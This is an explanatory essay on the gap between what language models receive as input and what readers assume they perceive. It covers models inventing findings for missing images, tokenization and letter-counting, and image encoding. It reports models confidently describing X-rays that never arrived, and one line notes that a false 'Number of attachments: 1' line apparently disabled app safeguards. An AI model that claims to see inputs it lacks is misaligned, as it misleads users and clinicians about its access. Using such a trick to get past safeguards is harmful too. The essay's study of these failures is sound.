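# How language models' inputs differ from the perception readers attribute to them

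## What separates an input from a perception

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text, and many now take in images and sound too. Some of their answers read like the words of a person who has looked at something. Suppose a user attaches an X-ray and types, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The upload fails without an error message, so the model receives only the question. It still reports a slightly displaced fracture of the sixth rib on the left.

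In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about images that were not attached, including one about a patient's possible broken rib. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage and note that a failed upload or forgotten attachment can cause one in ordinary use. When they asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, to interpret a chest X-ray that did not exist, it returned a radiology report with the usual headings, ending with "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected".

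Language models asked about an image they never received often make up an answer, which looks just as it would if the image had arrived. Developers know about this failure and it is avoidable, but progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a question about an unavailable image among the tasks on which earlier models made up answers. In training, OpenAI rewarded its GPT-5 reasoning model for admitting that it could not do these tasks. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 made up answers more often than its predecessor, partly because some test prompts required only a number and left no room for an objection. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made up nothing on 93.8% of prompts with missing attachments or unfilled blanks, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that model's system card.

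### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which come from a fixed list and are each roughly a word or a piece of a word. Each token then gets an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it inside the model. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a second list of numbers marks the token's position in the sequence. The number of positions is limited, so a model has a context window, the stretch of input it can take into account at one time. Pictures also enter as embeddings if the system has a vision encoder, a trained network that converts them. The input is everything that goes into the model for one computation, in a numerical form that the user never sees.

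From the input the model computes a probability for every token on its list: how likely each one is to come next. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) writes this as a map

$$p_{\theta}: \mathcal{V}^{\text{Fin}} \longrightarrow \Delta(\mathcal{V})$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the list of tokens, $\mathcal{V}^{\text{Fin}}$ is the set of all finite sequences of them, and $\Delta(\mathcal{V})$ is the set of probability distributions over the list. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. To write an answer, the program samples one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each prediction therefore rests on the question plus the answer so far, a process that *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls "astonishingly simple".

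In the X-ray example, once the model has written "sixth rib", those words become part of the input for every later token, and a remark about displacement follows from them much as it would in a real report. No step in this loop checks whether there is a picture. Reasoning models use the same loop to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Asadi and colleagues found descriptions of nonexistent images in those steps too.

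The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text, and often pictures and audio, through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. People who write radiology reports have usually seen the X-rays, but a model trained on the text of those reports gets only the text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, for instance through curated conversations and rewards for answers that people prefer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the model as able to play many characters, and post-training as making it good at predicting the lines of one of them, the Assistant.

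An assistant that handles images has learned from examples that contain them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains that if every example includes an image, training doesn't determine what the model does without one. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the answers in its examples, and how the model would respond without an image has no effect on that number. Suppose the model makes up for a missing image by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for such a question. Images tend to be collected because they show something noteworthy, so the likely image for a question about a fracture is one that shows a fracture.

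This would explain why the diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues collected for nonexistent scans leaned so heavily towards disease, but the mechanism is still conjecture. They similarly suggest that models learn to skip the image because the text alone is so often enough, and they state that they have not identified the internal workings.

### Four questions in one word

The word "perceive" combines four questions: what information arrived, whether it affected the output, whether the system represents the object its words describe, and whether it experiences anything. The answers nearly always go together for a radiologist looking at an X-ray, so one word is enough in ordinary speech, but they do not go together when a model describes an X-ray that is missing from its input.

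It is on record that, in the failed upload, the model received the tokens of the question but no image. The question was still informative, because it mentioned a chest X-ray and presupposed a visible fracture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, filters and other software. A thumbnail on the user's screen belongs to the system, so it doesn't prove that the picture reached the model.

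Asadi and colleagues noticed that consumer apps flagged missing images more often than the programming interfaces developers use to reach the same models, and they suspect that the apps have extra safeguards. Adding the false line "Number of attachments: 1" to the input, above the question, seemed to switch those safeguards off.

Even when an image uploads successfully, it may make no difference to the model's answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined models that answer questions about medical images and found that 68 to 74% of their responses contained new statements about the image's content. For one model, which had been trained by reinforcement learning with images, the final answer did not vary with the image in about 61% of the cases where it made such a statement. On a set of radiology questions, the figure was close to 70%.

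If a model's answer stays the same when the image changes, that is only weak evidence that the model ignored the image. When the wording of the question already favours the correct answer, the image can affect the model's computation without changing its answer. A more sensitive test tracks the probabilities of all the possible answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses such a measure, which is zero only if the probabilities stay the same whatever the image. The paper also found that images improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain, so a general claim that models do or do not use images is unlikely to hold.

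Representation is harder to define. In a modest sense, a system represents an object when something inside it varies with the object's features and guides what the system does about the object. A language model might represent a broken rib in this sense if its input includes an actual X-ray. In networks that process images, the first layers tend to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into whole objects. Without an X-ray, nothing inside the model can vary with this patient's ribs, and the model has only what it learned in training about rib fractures in general.

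Asadi and colleagues collected two replies that show the difference. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that did not exist, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with textbook detail. The detail is true of kidneys and hearts in general, but it did not describe any particular kidney or heart.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that mirages leave a trace that researchers can recover from a model's internal activity. Something inside the model therefore differs even when the wording gives no sign of it. This does not establish that the model represents the image as missing, because the model may not use that trace when writing its answer.

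A model can also misrepresent an image it was given. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave six models 856 real chest X-rays, and the models still invented findings, the most severe of them on normal X-rays. These are hallucinations in the usual sense, false details about an image the model was given, whereas in a mirage the model is wrong about the whole situation.

The first two answers leave open whether the model experiences anything. A dreamer can see a broken rib with no X-ray in the room, and a motion-sensing lamp responds to a passer-by, though hardly anyone thinks it sees her. So whether the file reached the model is not evidence either way about whether the model has experiences. Whether a model could have an Umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as it exists for an organism, is a separate question.

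### The gap and its two directions

"The film shows a fracture" is a perceptual report, meaning that it reads as a statement of what its source senses. A reader who believes that the model looked at a film is attributing perception to it, often without noticing. The gap is the difference between what the reader thinks the model perceived and what its input contained and its output depended on.

The definition deliberately leaves out representation and experience because they are harder to test than what it includes. Researchers can ask readers what they believe, inspect the input, and run the model again with part of the input removed (input ablation). Testing for representation requires tools that measure a model's internal activity, and there is no agreed test for experience. The definition must cover both what the input contained and whether the model's answer depended on it. If it covered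 only the input's contents, a model that received an X-ray but whose answer did not depend on it would show no gap.

Readers can overestimate or underestimate what a model has access to. The user whose upload failed overestimated it, but she could have noticed the mistake by checking the attachment. Asadi and colleagues worry more about automated chains of programs, in which an image is lost at one step, the model invents a finding, and the next program treats that finding as a fact about a patient.

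The opposite mistake, claiming that a model lacked information it had, gets less attention, perhaps because it sounds cautious. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models receive sequences of symbols and do not perceive environments, bodies or emotional signals. Using a conversation transcript as their example, they write that a person would hear the tension in a voice that makes a remark a threat, while for a language model "none of these signals exist".

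The transcript does leave out the voice, but a person reading it cannot hear the voice either, so the example compares two inputs as much as two kinds of mind. Quattrociocchi and colleagues concede that newer models accept images, audio and video, but call this access "fundamentally derivative" because the model receives embeddings and does not explore the world with a body. That may be a good reason to avoid the word "perceive", but it does not show that the information is absent. A model that receives a recording as sound may also receive some of the tension in the voice, though most of it is lost if other software first turns the speech into plain text.

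The mistake also has practical consequences. Someone who is sure that a chatbot cannot really see may send it a photo of a form without covering their home address. Whether or not this counts as seeing, the address can reach the model and appear in an answer.

Readers also can't rely on the model to correct either mistake. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) took tasks that combine text with images, withheld one of the two, and asked ten models whether restoring it would change their answer, then restored it to check. On MM-IMDb, a collection of film posters and plot summaries, the answer changed in a median of 77.6% of cases, but the models had typically predicted only 13.9% of those changes. On two other tasks, they typically predicted none. So a model can understate the effect of a missing picture or text, as in these tests, as well as imply that it had a picture when it didn't, as with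 the invented rib fracture.

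## How text is divided into tokens before a model receives it

Even when the whole of a typed question reaches a language model, it arrives as a series of numbers that the writer would not recognise. The writer typed single letters, but many of these numbers stand for several letters. Which letters are grouped together depends on how often they appeared side by side in a sample of text that the developers collected before training the model.

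### From characters to embeddings

A computer stores text as bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Under UTF-8, the usual standard, the six letters of "lowest" are stored as 108, 111, 119, 101, 115 and 116. English letters take one byte each, é takes two, and most Chinese characters take three.

A few models work directly from bytes. Most developers avoid this because it makes the sequence longer, which takes more computation and fills the context window sooner. Their tokenizers group the bytes into tokens instead. With the small list worked out below, "lowest" becomes three tokens: lo, w and est.

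Each token has a number, which is its place on the list. If lo is number 12, w is 9 and est is 11, the model receives "lowest" as the sequence 12, 9, 11. The number 11 identifies the token est but contains no information about its letters. Chat systems add other tokens, such as those that mark who is speaking, and pictures are similarly divided into patches.

The model then looks up the embedding for each number. In the simplest design, it adds the list that marks the token's position:

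$$x_i = E_{t_i} + p_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of the $i$-th token, $E_{t_i}$ is the matching row in a table that has one row per token, and $p_i$ is the list for position $i$. The network's first layer, or stage, works on $x_i$. Many newer models leave out $p_i$ and account for position later, when they compare tokens with one another. Both designs number positions by token. In "lowest", the token "est" has position 3 although its "t" is the sixth letter, so no number in the input stands for "sixth letter".

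### Building the list by counting pairs

Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that "tokenization" refers both to making the list of tokens and to using it to divide text. Byte-pair encoding is a widely used method for both. To make the list, it starts with a sample text and a list of single characters or bytes. It counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in the sample, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the list, and repeats this until the list reaches the size the developer chose.

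The count for a pair $(a,b)$ is

$$c(a,b)=\sum_{w} f(w)\,n_w(a,b)$$

where $f(w)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the sample and $n_w(a,b)$ is the number of times $a$ comes directly before $b$ in that word as currently divided.

Suppose the sample contains "low" 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. Pairs are counted only within words, word endings are not marked, and ties go to the pair that comes first alphabetically. At the start, e–s and s–t are tied as the most frequent pairs, with 9 occurrences each (6 in "newest" and 3 in "widest"), so e–s is chosen. The pair w–e occurs 8 times, and l–o and o–w occur 7 times each.

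| Merge | Count | low | lower | newest | widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| e + s → es | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
| es + t → est | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| l + o → lo | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |

The first merge also reduces the count for w–e from 8 to 2, because the e in "newest" is now part of es. l–o and o–w are then tied at 7 for the third merge, and l–o is chosen because it comes first alphabetically. The list now has thirteen tokens. The numbers used above come from numbering the ten letters from 0 to 9 in alphabetical order and the merges from 10.

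To divide a new word, the tokenizer splits it into single letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For example, "lowest", which does not occur in the sample, goes from l o w e s t to l o w es t, then to l o w est, and finally to lo w est.

Small decisions by the developer change this result. A fourth merge would join lo and w, splitting "lowest" into low and est. If the algorithm had broken the last tie by merging o and w instead, the tokens would be l, ow and est. The algorithm produced est only because two words in the sample share those letters, not because they form the English superlative ending. It produced lo, which means nothing, by the same procedure.

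### What "shaped by training" means here

Frequency counts determine which strings are in a tokenizer's vocabulary. Training the model then determines each token's embedding and normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) stress in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that the tokenizer determines the form of the data before the model receives any of it.

Real lists are much longer than thirteen tokens. Llama 3, an open model family from Meta, has 128,256 tokens, and Google's Gemma has 256,000. A list's contents reflect the sample of text used to build it. Zimmerman and colleagues infer from the Chinese tokens on the list of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that its sample included a good deal of Chinese.

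If most of the text used to build a tokenizer is English, common English words get their own tokens, while words in a language that is rare in that text stay in fragments. The same message then takes more tokens in the rarer language, so it takes more computation to process and uses up more of the context window. Languages also differ in how much an unusual division affects a model's output. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compared models' outputs when the same string was divided in the default way, at random and character by character. Because the text stayed the same, any change in the output came from the division.

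Tokenizers split rare strings into shorter pieces, much as they do text in rare languages. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 3.17 characters per token for English words and 1.89 for random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers also split uncommon English words in places where a dictionary would not. For example, one tokenizer in their test divided "undeclared" into "unde", "cl" and "ared". A string can also be common enough in the sample used to build the tokenizer to get its own token, but rarely occur in the text used to train the model. The token's embedding then gets little training, a problem that Schaeffer and Koyejo list among the known effects of tokenizers.

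### Whether hidden letters explain miscounting

For years, people showed that chatbots were unreliable by asking how many r's there are in "strawberry", to which models often answered two. The popular explanation is that the model has no access to the letters because it receives tokens.

Seeing a letter could mean perceiving its shape or knowing its identity. Text input never includes shape. Zimmerman and colleagues note that ChatGPT cannot perceive what a c looks like, though someone can describe it in words as a circle with a piece missing. Using bytes would not help with that, since 99, the byte for c, does not describe the letter's shape. But counting letters does not require knowing their shapes, and the popular explanation is about identity, meaning which letters the token contains.

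A person who reads "17" and has to count the e's in its name is in a similar position. The letters are not on the page, so she recalls the spelling and counts four. A model can learn spellings too, because its training text contains dictionaries, typing errors and words spelled out letter by letter. Kaushal and Mahowald proposed in 2022 that some of this knowledge also comes from the different ways the tokenizer divides related strings.

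If hidden letters cause the errors, the errors should depend on how the tokenizer divides words. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this on 175,000 strings, spread evenly over lengths from 4 to 10 characters. Seven models performed four tasks: counting a given letter, counting the different letters in a string, and finding the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. The models had to answer with only a number. The table gives accuracy, followed by the correlation between a correct answer and each of four properties of the question, averaged across the seven models. A negative correlation means models did worse as the property increased.

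| Task | Average accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | Correct answer (count or position) | Word length | Number of tokens | Length of token holding the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 77.3% | 89.5% | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.05 | |
| Count different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.14 | |
| Find first occurrence | 43.6% | 64.7% | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find last occurrence | 32.4% | 63.1% | 0.07 | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

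The strawberry question, which asks how many times a letter occurs in a word, was the easiest of the four tasks. Errors were more closely related to the number of times the letter occurred than to the number of tokens in the word. For GPT-4o, the best model in the test, accuracy had a correlation of −0.34 with the number of occurrences and 0.01 with the number of tokens. The model had more trouble counting three r's than one, regardless of how the tokenizer divided the word.

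By contrast, when GPT-4o had to find a letter's position in a word, its accuracy had the strongest negative correlation with the length of the token containing the letter (−0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last). This would be expected if position information gives the order of the tokens but not of the letters inside them, which the model would have to recall. The pattern is less clear for the other models. Averaged over all seven models, errors in finding the first occurrence correlated more strongly with the letter's position in the word than with token length.

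All these correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.31 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between right and wrong answers. The number of tokens is also a crude measure of how much tokenization obscures a word's letters, because a four-letter word and a ten-letter word get the same score if each is a single token. And all seven models use tokens of several letters, so a comparison between words would not reveal a difficulty that affected every word equally.

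Larni and colleagues put more weight on the tokenizer. They tested eight open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on tasks that included counting all the characters in a string. In 25 of 197 comparisons, English words and random strings of matching lengths gave clearly different results, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier. The shorter tokens in random strings can explain this, but familiarity can't, since no model has been trained on random strings.

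Their other main result was that, without written reasoning, the models' accuracy at giving the length of English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. This result is harder to interpret. Words with more tokens are also usually longer and rarer, so the decline may have several causes. The popular explanation, that models fail at such tasks because tokens hide the letters, does not easily account for the high accuracy on one-token words. Each of these words reaches the model as a single number with every letter hidden, yet the models gave the right length for 43 of 44.

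A more direct test keeps the model and the word the same and changes only how the word is divided. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,001 counting questions about the most common letter in a token of 5 to 10 characters. The model counted better when it received the text character by character, even though it had been trained on the ordinary division. Tokenization therefore contributes to miscounting, at least in this model, but CHARBENCH suggests that tokenization is a poor guide to which words a model will get wrong.

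### Where spelling appears inside the network

Researchers test whether a model encodes information about a word's letters by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the word's first letter, from the model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds on words that were not in its training data, the numbers carry information about that property, though the model may not use it.

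In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four open models single tokens of at least five letters and, after a few examples, had them write out the letters one by one. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, while Amber, which has a much shorter token list, spelled 58.9% correctly. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and were less accurate on later letters.

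In the three models with long token lists, a probe on the embeddings recovered a token's first letter with over 80% accuracy, but was less accurate for each later letter. In Amber, even the first letter was hard to recover. Probes on later layers were much more accurate, with a sharp rise that Hiraoka and Inui call a breakthrough. In Llama 3 8B, this rise came a little under halfway through the network. In three of the four models, it occurred in the layer that drew most heavily on the token being spelled.

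They conclude that the embedding holds only part of the spelling and that later layers reconstruct the rest. The comparison is slightly uneven because the probes on later layers read the model's state after it had written some of the letters, and e is easier to guess after t, o and k.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, avoided this by reading the word's tokens in a sentence that contains no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." They compared each probe with the best guess from simple facts about the word, such as its length. In all 16 open models they tested, the word's tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of that information was already in the embedding.

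Some of it may be knowledge of tokens rather than spelling. In the toy list above, "newest" and "widest" both end in the token "est", so a probe that learns from one word that "est" goes with a final "t" will get the other right. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the test words separate from the training words but allowed the two sets to share tokens.

Acharya and colleagues also found a second signal in the later half of the network, at the point where the model was about to answer. It appeared only when the prompt asked about the letters, and it was stronger in larger models. A probe for the last letter did worse at that point than on the word's own tokens in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but better in Phi-4, which has 14 billion. They can't tell whether the larger model works something out at that stage, gathers information from several tokens, or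 only puts what it has into a form that a probe reads more easily.

So some spelling information is available inside these models before they answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to this information when models are asked to count. They gave open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters 10,000 questions, with answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and took the most likely next token as the model's answer. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered 1 whatever the word, and Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

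Datta and colleagues' probes still recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy from most layers when they read the last token of the word. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy stayed below 80% in the one model they examined at several positions. They also applied the model's output step to earlier layers, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the last two layers, the correct answer became less likely relative to the model's stock answer. They conclude that the models often compute the count and then suppress it.

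The first reason to doubt the strong form of that conclusion is that a probe for counts can succeed without counting. A word needs some length to contain the same letter three times, so length alone helps the probe predict the count. Acharya and colleagues found this problem in their own first counting task, where only 2 of 16 models beat the best guess from simple facts about the word. After they removed these clues, 14 of 16 did, though by smaller margins than 80% accuracy might suggest. They point out that Datta and colleagues did not use the usual control tasks.

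The second limitation is that Datta and colleagues traced the suppression on about 100 questions that the models had answered wrongly. On such questions, the right answer must rank below a wrong one by the last layer, so part of its decline follows from the choice of questions. They also copied internal activity from one question into another and found that one component in the last layer of a Qwen model made the right answer less likely, which gives some independent support for suppression. It seems that small models hold some information about letter counts that they fail to use, and that nobody has yet measured well how much.

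### Spelling the word out first

CHARBENCH and the study by Datta and colleagues both required the model to answer immediately. In ordinary use, a chatbot can write more before it answers. If it first writes "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter becomes a separate token in the input for the rest of the response. The model then no longer has to retrieve the spelling and count the letters in one step, though it will be counting from a misspelled word if it made a mistake in the spelling.

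There is little evidence on how well current frontier models handle spelling. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models correctly counted the r's in "strawberry", but still made mistakes with made-up words and misspellings, including a "strawberry" with an extra r. The examples are hand-picked screenshots, which show that these failures occur but not how often. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself.

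*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far models can count items in a sequence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting in 400 of 460 replies, even though it was told to give only a number. With replies capped at 128 tokens, its measured limit was 39 to 65 items, roughly where it began to count in writing and ran into the cap. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the limit was 320 to 424 items, so having more room to write helps with counting. The items were not letters inside words, so the test doesn't show how reliably such a model spells.

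In smaller models, written reasoning has mixed effects. When Larni and colleagues turned on reasoning for Qwen3.6-27B and gave it four examples, its accuracy at recognising palindromes fell from 95.2% to 88.6%. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on the easier tasks. No model they tested could reliably copy out the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, with or without reasoning. The best score with four examples was 6.75%. Spelling out a whole document to number its characters would take thousands of tokens.

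### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes gets every letter as a separate input, so it doesn't face the obstacle that the popular explanation blames. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte models and ordinary token models at five sizes, from 200 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested them on CUTE, a set of tasks about the make-up of words. The tasks include spelling "there", saying whether it contains a c, and adding a b after every e to get "thebreb" (*StochasTok*, 2025). The byte models scored over 99% at every size, while the token models' scores rose with size from 70% to 81%.

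Other byte models have done far worse on the same tasks. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared a byte model called AU-Net with a token model. AU-Net scored higher on spelling (97.3% against 91.5%) but lower on inserting a letter (7.8% against 9.6%), and both scored about 2% on swapping two letters. On whether a word contains a given letter, AU-Net scored 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%, even though all the letters were in its input.

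Practice may explain much of the difference. *Bolmo* (2025), which converted a token model to bytes, found that byte models did not learn about letters during a short training run unless the data included exercises on them. These exercises made up about 75 million tokens, or 0.04% of the training data. The original token model, Olmo 3, scored 56.9 on the CUTE benchmark. After further training on the same data, it scored 72.9 while still reading tokens, and the byte version scored 78.6, so most of the improvement came without changing what the model could read.

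A model that reads bytes has about four times as many positions to process as one that reads tokens, because a typical token covers about four bytes. Wang and colleagues found that their byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation. They measured this in bits per byte, but Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this measure isn't neutral, since even untrained models get different scores depending on their tokenizer.

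The byte models start from single letters but also ended up with something like tokens, so grouping letters apparently still helps. When Wang and colleagues had one of these models copy a string of words without spaces, its middle layers drew mainly on a few positions near the ends of words. They then made 7 of its 28 layers work on averages over short stretches of text, and the model performed nearly as well as before.

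### What a miscount shows about access

When a chatbot counts two r's in "strawberry", the popular explanation is that its input did not contain the letters as separate items. That is true, but it is equally true when the chatbot correctly counts three. We can't tell from the miscount alone whether the model lacked the spelling, had it but failed to use it, or lost count. Similarly, if a person who read "17" counted three e's in "seventeen" instead of four, nobody would conclude that she couldn't see the page or didn't know the word.

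Repeating the question with the letters separated can help show why a model miscounted. If the model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" but gets "s t r a w b e r r y" right, tokenization probably contributed to the error. If it gets both wrong, it has trouble counting letters even when it has them, as AU-Net had trouble inserting letters.

A correct answer is no clearer as evidence, because a model that has met the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" during training can answer "three" without using the spelling. Made-up words rule out a memorised answer, but tokenizers tend to break them into shorter pieces, so the model receives more of the spelling than it would with an ordinary word.

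## How images and sound are converted into model inputs

A language model receives the typed word "strawberry" as tokens. A photo of the same word on a jam jar contains only pixel colours, and the model has to work out the letters from them. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how many pixels remain after software prepares the photo.

### From pixels to embeddings

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. A phone photo has millions of pixels, so software usually shrinks it before the model processes it. Many designs from the early 2020s use images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3).

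The software then divides the image into square patches. If each patch is 14 by 14 pixels, 16 fit along each side, making 256 patches of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers each. This step loses nothing (256 × 588 is again 150,528), but the patch edges don't depend on what the picture shows, so one may run through the middle of a letter.

The vision encoder turns each patch into an embedding, starting with

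$$z_i = W p_i + e_i$$

where $p_i$ is the list of 588 numbers in patch $i$, $W$ is a table of weights that training adjusts, and $e_i$ marks the patch's place in the image. Unlike tokens, patches have no table of embeddings to look up. The encoder computes every embedding afresh, and a slightly redder patch can get a slightly different one.

Later layers of the encoder combine information from different patches, so the embedding of a brown patch can reflect that the patch is part of a dog. A component called the projector then converts each embedding to the length that the language model uses for tokens, for example from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. The language model processes the image and question embeddings together as a single sequence, such as 256 from the image followed by 12 from the question.

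Shrinking an image before it is encoded can destroy small print. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is 2,480 pixels wide and 3,508 high, and a lower-case x in 8-point type is about 17 pixels tall. Reducing the page to a height of 224 pixels makes everything about 15.7 times smaller, so the x is about one pixel tall and a single patch covers roughly five lines of text. No encoder can recover the wording from that, so any clause the model quotes from the page is a guess.

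At full size, the page would make more than 44,000 patches, which would take far more computation and might not fit in the context window. Newer systems compromise, for instance by accepting larger images, cutting them into tiles or merging neighbouring patches. In either case, the user still sees the sharp original on screen.

### What an encoder learns to keep

Many vision encoders learned from images paired with captions. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its training takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions and lowers the loss

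$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)\big|_{j=i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the embedding of image $i$ and that of caption $j$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss falls when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. CLIP adds a matching term in which images and captions swap roles.

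Suppose an image is captioned "a clock on a kitchen wall". The encoder needs to represent the clock and the kitchen to distinguish this image from those of dogs and beaches in the same batch. The time on the clock would help only if the caption mentioned it. Training therefore does little to make the encoder keep the time, though it doesn't force the encoder to discard it.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues collected pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically although people can easily see a difference, and found that chatbots often failed on questions about that difference. One remedy is to train encoders on images alone, for example by predicting hidden parts of a picture. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) review work in which such encoders matched or beat CLIP on questions about images, including ones about text and charts.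 The image-only encoders also kept improving at 7 billion parameters, where CLIP levelled off. A good encoder therefore doesn't need to be trained on captions, and training on them may limit large encoders.

The details a language model can use also depend on how developers join it to the encoder. In a common design, they train the encoder first and then attach it to a model that has learned only from text. If they leave the encoder unchanged, the details it drops can't be recovered, but further training on questions about images can reward the use of details that captions omit. Other developers train one network on images and text together, sometimes without a separate encoder. This removes the bottleneck between the two parts, but the network may still not use a detail that rarely helps it predict the next token.

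### Counting, tracing and reading

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) showed that leading models failed at tasks most people would find trivial. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes several of these tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross, naming a circled letter and saying whether two circles overlap. The pictures were plain drawings, so a model could not rely on what usually appears in photographs.

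Newer models do much better on some tasks of this kind. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 questions about images, each of which three people had answered correctly. They gave eight models three attempts per question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. Their scores varied widely by task:

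| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Grid recognition | 92.6% | 63.0% |
| Line tracing | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Mirror images | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Charts | 78.7% | 67.4% |
| Character recognition | 53.9% | 66.9% |
| Counting | 27.5% | 22.9% |

The gap between people and models is partly due to how Su and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that all three people got right and removed those that models had mastered. The people could also zoom in on the original images. GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% therefore doesn't mean that it gets a third of everyday questions wrong, but the pattern across tasks is informative. Su and colleagues shrank the images for Qwen-3.8-Max and not for GPT-6 Astra, yet Qwen recognised characters better, so image size can't be the only limit on reading.

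In one of their examples, a picture contained 106 rings of the same colour, and GPT-6 Astra counted 56, 78 and 121 in its three attempts. Another picture had a jagged speech bubble containing the made-up word "cirto". Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in every attempt, apparently because that word suited the bubble. Su and colleagues caution, however, that such examples do not establish a cause.

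Models can name an object's colour correctly even when that colour is unusual. Xie and Alanwar changed the colours of objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple. Six open models named the colour shown in 64 to 79% of the clear pictures. When the question said "banana" instead of "object", the probability of that answer fell by 4 to 9 percentage points. The word made the models more likely to answer yellow, but the picture usually had more influence.

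Counting may be hard for a different reason. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, found that models counted reliably when a picture contained one kind of shape but often failed when it contained several. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) suggests that this happens because the features of different objects overlap when a network processes many objects at once. The overlap can also make a model report a red circle when the picture shows a red square next to a green circle. People reduce this interference by attending to one object at a time.

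Models also beat people at some visual tasks. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested perceptual grouping, such as seeing separate dots as a line. People scored 0.719, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.688, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.825 and 0.851. Whether models see better or worse than people therefore depends on the model and the task.

### Visual illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal discs look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A model that calls them equal may have compared the discs, or it may have recognised a figure explained many times in its training text.

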